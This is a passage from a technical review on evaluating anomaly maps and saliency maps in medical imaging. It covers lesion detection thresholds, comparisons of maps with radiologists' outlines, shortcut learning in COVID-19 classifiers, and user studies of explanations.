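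They tested this on T1 slices with 171 lesions that experts had marked with boxes. They set each method's threshold so that normal scans gave at most 5% false positives, and counted a lesion as found if the map marked at least a tenth of its box. Their method found 147 lesions, and the best competitor, the denoising autoencoder, found 90. A tenth of a box is a lenient requirement, and on a stricter measure that also penalizes marks on healthy tissue, their method scored 37.9% and the autoencoder 29.0%.

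Much of the gain seems to come from the new way of comparing images rather than from the decoder. The decoder is a modified version of an existing model, which found 82 lesions with ordinary residuals. Without the main change to the decoder's training, the new method still found 128. If nothing else differed, the comparison accounts for 46 of the 65 additional lesions.

The main drawback of feature-based methods is lower resolution. According to *MedIAnomaly*, features lose the exact shapes and borders of abnormal regions, which makes small lesions hard to locate. The results for FAE and PatchCore on MS are consistent with this. However, when Frotscher and colleagues compared strokes of similar size on familiar and unfamiliar scanners, most feature-based methods did about equally well on both, while most image-based methods did significantly worse on unfamiliar scanners for the largest strokes.

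### Anchoring to the measurements

All these corrections start from a finished scan, but a generative model that reconstructs a scan from incomplete measurements may already have weakened a lesion. Tricard and colleagues propose splitting the image into components and comparing the measurement noise in each with the variation among normal images. If the noise is small enough by comparison, the component keeps its measured value, and the model fills in only the rest. On average over repeated scans, the reconstruction then fully preserves the part of the lesion that lies in the measured components, whatever the model has learned.

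Anchoring was tested with eight generative models on brain tumours, using a quarter of the usual measurements. The threshold was fixed beforehand on tumour-free slices. Anchoring raised average sensitivity from 20.2% to 44.1%, while the false alarm rate hardly changed (3.2% and 3.3%). The models that did worst without anchoring improved most. For tumours 11 to 23 mm across, sensitivity remained low, rising from 6.9% to 10.1% at one false mark per four slices.

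The anchored images are noisier because the protected components keep their measurement noise. Average SSIM with the true image fell from 0.950 to 0.804, though most of the added noise seems to be in the empty background. The method also requires an accurate estimate of the measurement noise. In a CT test, underestimating that noise by 20% raised false alarms to between 13% and 18%. All the measurements were simulated, so the method's performance on raw data from a hospital scanner is unknown. Anchoring also doesn't correct errors in the healthy reference.

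### The map of a normal image

As a control, each of these remedies needs maps from normal images that were not used in training or in choosing the settings. The images should come from people similar in age and sex to the intended patients, and from the same kind of scanner. The threshold must stay fixed, since PatchCore's false alarms rose almost sixtyfold between two groups of healthy people.

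A threshold derived from theory still needs this check. Tricard and colleagues derived one that should keep false alarms below 5% if the healthy reference is perfect. They had to estimate the reference, and the threshold flagged every healthy MRI slice, so they fitted new thresholds on other healthy slices. Those slices came from tumour patients, at levels of the brain that the tumour didn't reach. Frotscher and colleagues object in general to treating such slices as healthy, because the rest of a brain with a lesion may not be healthy.

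Even a very low percentage of wrongly marked voxels can add up to many voxels. On a familiar scanner, Disyre marked 0.04% of healthy voxels on average. In a brain of 1.4 million voxels, that is about 560 voxels, while the average MS lesion in one of the collections used by Meissen and colleagues has 106. Researchers should therefore also report how many separate marks a healthy person's map contains, how large they are and where they lie.

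The control needs to be paired with a test on lesions, because a decoder that copies its input gives a blank map for everyone, with or without lesions. The denoising autoencoder had both the lowest error on healthy scans and the lowest Dice score for MS of the methods compared.

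## Comparison with expert markings and studies of users

Lesion outlines are a fairly direct test of a difference map, which is supposed to mark whatever is abnormal. Researchers also compare classifiers' attribution maps with regions drawn by doctors. But a classifier may not use the lesion, so this comparison measures plausibility. It can help assess faithfulness only if separate evidence shows that the model relies on the region the doctors marked.

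### Scoring a map against a radiologist

The pointing game takes the map's highest-scoring pixel and counts a hit if that pixel lies inside the expert's region. The share of hits over many images is the hit rate. Intersection over union (IoU) also takes the extent of the region into account. Software applies a threshold to the map to get a marked region $A$ and compares it with the expert's region $B$:

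$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the map marks 300 pixels, including all 100 that the expert marked, the IoU is one third. The two scores can disagree. In an example from *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), a map for fluid around the lungs scored a hit, but its IoU was only 0.078.

Saporta and colleagues tested seven attribution methods on chest X-rays with ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew a second set as an expert benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its average IoU was 26.6% lower than the second group's and its hit rate 29.4% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, which Grad-CAM's 14-by-14 grid is too coarse to outline. The radiologists also agreed only loosely about borders. The highest average IoU between the two groups for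 any finding was 0.720, and Grad-CAM scored higher than the second group on consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) used a much simpler baseline. They averaged all the expert markings in their training and validation data into one map and used it for every patient. The table gives average precision for this map, for the best and worst of eight attribution methods, and for networks trained on expert markings.

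| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of expert markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which sums integrated gradients scores over image segments, was significantly better than a map that ignores both the patient and the network. But XRAI failed the randomisation test, because even with all the network's weights scrambled, its maps resembled the originals more than two different patients' maps resemble each other. For pneumonia, SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients matched the expert boxes better when the network had random weights than when it was trained.

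The average map does well because diseases tend to appear in the same places. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect by moving the box derived from each map without changing its size. For enlarged hearts, one of these repositioned boxes passed the loosest overlap test every time. Grad-CAM and its forerunner, class activation mapping, beat the repositioned boxes on only two to four of the other seven findings. In the collection of Saporta and colleagues, radiologists beat them on four to seven of seven or eight findings, so the control isn't impossibly strict.

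Eye tracking has a similar problem. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) reports an average correlation of 0.632 between different radiologists' gaze maps, and 0.437 between the gaze maps and the best Grad-CAM version. On a shuffled score, which discounts places where radiologists look on any X-ray, the radiologists' agreement with each other was only 0.028.

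Newer architectures haven't closed the gap. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) compared a convolutional network with a vision transformer on 520 findings. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for the convolutional network and 0.381 for the transformer, against 0.888 for radiologists. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks of both kinds. Methods related to Grad-CAM scored highest against bounding boxes on most of the networks, but pixel-level masks showed that these scores had largely saturated, since a broad blob can fill a box without following the outline of the object inside it.

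### What a match or a miss can mean

Saporta and colleagues point out that a low score has three possible explanations, which the score alone can't distinguish. The map may correctly show that the model uses the wrong region, the map may be wrong while the model uses the right region, or both may be at fault.

The COVID-19 classifiers in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) are an example of the first case. One training set took its positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and its negative ones from a single American hospital, so any difference between the sources also predicted the diagnosis. The attribution maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also frequently marked arrows, the shoulders, the edges of the image and the letters that label the patient's left or right side. These maps would have scored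 poorly against a radiologist's outline of the disease.

Other evidence suggests that the maps were right. The classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the expected direction, and by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the picture also raised the odds. The researchers also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa, and these networks often added or removed markers. The classifiers usually assigned the edited X-rays to the new class, but this is weaker evidence because the edits changed the lungs too. The marker swap is the most convincing test because it changes one suspected feature and has a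 control.

Good performance at a second hospital wouldn't have ruled out shortcuts either. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patients' positioning carried over between their datasets, so a network could use them in both. A later study, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, reports gradient maps that marked monitor wires, tubes and annotations, but describes these only as possible shortcuts. Confirming that a network relies on them would require edits like the marker swap.

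A high score is ambiguous too. Qiu's own method, PACE, multiplies a class activation map by a second map, which shows how unusual each patch is compared with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays. The second map comes from a separate network, so it contains no information about the classifier. With a minimum IoU of 0.1, PACE located 63.6% of the findings, compared with 52.7% for class activation mapping alone. Qiu also compared both maps with an occlusion map of the classifier on a 16 by 16 grid. The rank correlation was 0.154 for PACE and 0.223 for class activation mapping. PACE therefore agreed better with the radiologists and worse with the classifier. (Its advantage in overlap also depends on how the software draws a box around the map, and disappeared under two other rules.)

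### Checking that the model uses the marked region

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, tried to remove the ambiguity by selecting the test cases. They studied six vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, and kept a question only if the model answered it correctly, changed its answer when an image generator erased the finding from the expert's region, and kept its answer when the generator altered the background instead. The remaining 3,940 cases provide good evidence that the model needs the marked region, so a map that misses it is probably wrong.

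None of the 11 existing attribution methods did well consistently. On one of the three collections, the best of them had an average IoU of 39.2%, but it covered 99.9% of the expert's region on average with a precision of 39.3%, so its boxes must have been far too large. Xiong and colleagues' own method, which blacks out anatomical regions one at a time, reached 54.3%, though it had an advantage there because its list of regions came from the same collection. On another collection, it scored 14.9%, compared with 13.6% for ordinary occlusion.

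This filter selects cases where the expert's region decides the answer, and such cases may be unusual. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) hid the marked region in 452 cases and counted how many correct answers changed. For enlarged hearts, 35.1% changed for MedGemma-1.5-4B, a medical model, 3.0% for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-32B, and 1.0% for a reference model that uses only the image. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that a model ignored the image. A large heart may still be recognisable from what surrounds the mask or from the mask's size.

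In *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan examined maps of attention, the weights with which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. The base version of MedGemma-4B concentrated its strongest attention slightly less on the expert's box than on boxes placed elsewhere (coverage scores of 0.037 and 0.042 to 0.052, respectively). The rank correlation between its attention and the effect of covering each patch was −0.098 on one collection and +0.061 on another. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so no heatmap could explain much about its answers.

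Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that the test is sound because two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed it. But the classifiers' results differ less from MedGemma's than this suggests. For one classifier, 20.9% of the Grad-CAM score fell inside the radiologists' masks, compared with 21.4% of the score in the best attention map for a version of MedGemma. The occlusion results are better evidence against the attention maps than the overlap scores.

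### Predicting a model and catching its errors

If a map shows what a model relies on, it should help people predict the model's answers. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), 64 participants predicted how a network would classify images. They were right 60.7% of the time with maps and 55.1% without, a small and barely statistically significant improvement (p = 0.045).

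*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes similar experiments, one with 242 participants, in which people first studied examples of a classifier's decisions. A control group saw maps that marked visually conspicuous areas and had nothing to do with the classifier. This group predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately than people who had seen no maps.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies, 47 of which compared maps with no maps. Among those 47, 55.3% reported a benefit, 70.2% no effect and 29.8% harm, with some studies reporting more than one outcome. Benefits usually appeared only where the AI was wrong if the task was about the AI, such as predicting its answer, and only where the AI was right if the task was to classify the image. The second pattern is worrying for medicine, where doctors most need protection from the AI's mistakes.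 The percentages are only a rough guide, however, because just 8.8% of the studies used experts in the subject of the images and barely half reported statistical analyses.

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether software could use the maps to flag likely errors. They divided the share of a map's score inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies. A ratio of 1 means the map doesn't favour the chest. For the convolutional network, the median ratio was between 1.55 and 1.67 at all three test sites, for both correct and false findings.

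At the training hospital, a correct finding had a more concentrated map than a false one 48% of the time, no better than chance. The network's own confidence ranked the correct finding higher 65% of the time. In data from two hospitals in Hanoi, the figures were 62% for map concentration and 69% for confidence. Combining the two with weights fitted at the training hospital made error detection worse in Hanoi, because a concentrated map was a slight sign of error at the training hospital but a sign of correctness in Hanoi. Concentration is a crude measure, since a map centred on the wrong lung can score as well as one centred on the correct lung. Chapagai and colleagues ran no experiment with doctors, who might notice things that the measure misses.

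### Helping people decide

In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 images without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. The design is weak because the radiologists always saw the maps second, so familiarity with the images could explain part of both changes. A heatmap over a nodule also hints at the model's answer, and the study reports no comparison with showing radiologists that answer alone.

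Other studies give readers the map together with more obviously helpful information. *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025) gave readers of 154 retinal photographs a heatmap along with lists of likely diseases and lesions, so any improvement could have come from the lists.

Maps can also lead doctors to reject a correct answer. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a malignant lesion that eight readers had at first judged benign. The model correctly called it malignant, but seven readers thought its heatmap was in the wrong place, and seven kept their original diagnosis. This case was chosen as an example of failure, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It is also unclear whether the map was unfaithful or the model had used something the readers didn't expect.

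Asking people which map they prefer avoids these complications but measures only how plausible the maps are. In *AIM* (2025), 107 people made 2,675 choices between maps from two networks, picking the one that focused better on the main object. They clearly preferred the new network's maps.

### Can an unfaithful map be useful?

A map can arguably help people without being fully faithful. A radiologist looking for a small lesion may benefit from a mark in the right place, whatever produced it. Qiu recommends PACE for this purpose and class activation mapping for anyone who wants to know why the classifier gave its answer. Müller notes that automated measures of fidelity typically do not match the results of user studies, so a more faithful map is not necessarily more helpful.

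Arun and colleagues reply that a network trained to locate the disease does this job better, as their results show. But training such a network requires expert outlines, which are expensive, so an attribution map may still be the best option available. The software should then present the map as a guess about where the lesion is. A doctor who mistakes it for the model's reasoning may trust a wrong answer because the highlighted area looks sensible. Müller cites studies in which people shown maps uncritically accepted wrong predictions. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which a systematically biased model made clinicians' decisions worse, and explanations did not offset the harm.

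The experiments in *Sparks of Explainability* support the reply for people who want to predict a model, but the misleading maps had no connection with the classifier, so the experiments don't show how faithful a map has to be before it helps. Finding out would require giving some readers the real map, some an equally plausible map unrelated to the model, and some the prediction alone. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) came close to this design. Three radiologists judged 160 X-rays with the prediction alone and then with a map. Ten of the maps were random and 10 were drawn from expert outlines. With so few of each, the study could have detected only a large difference.
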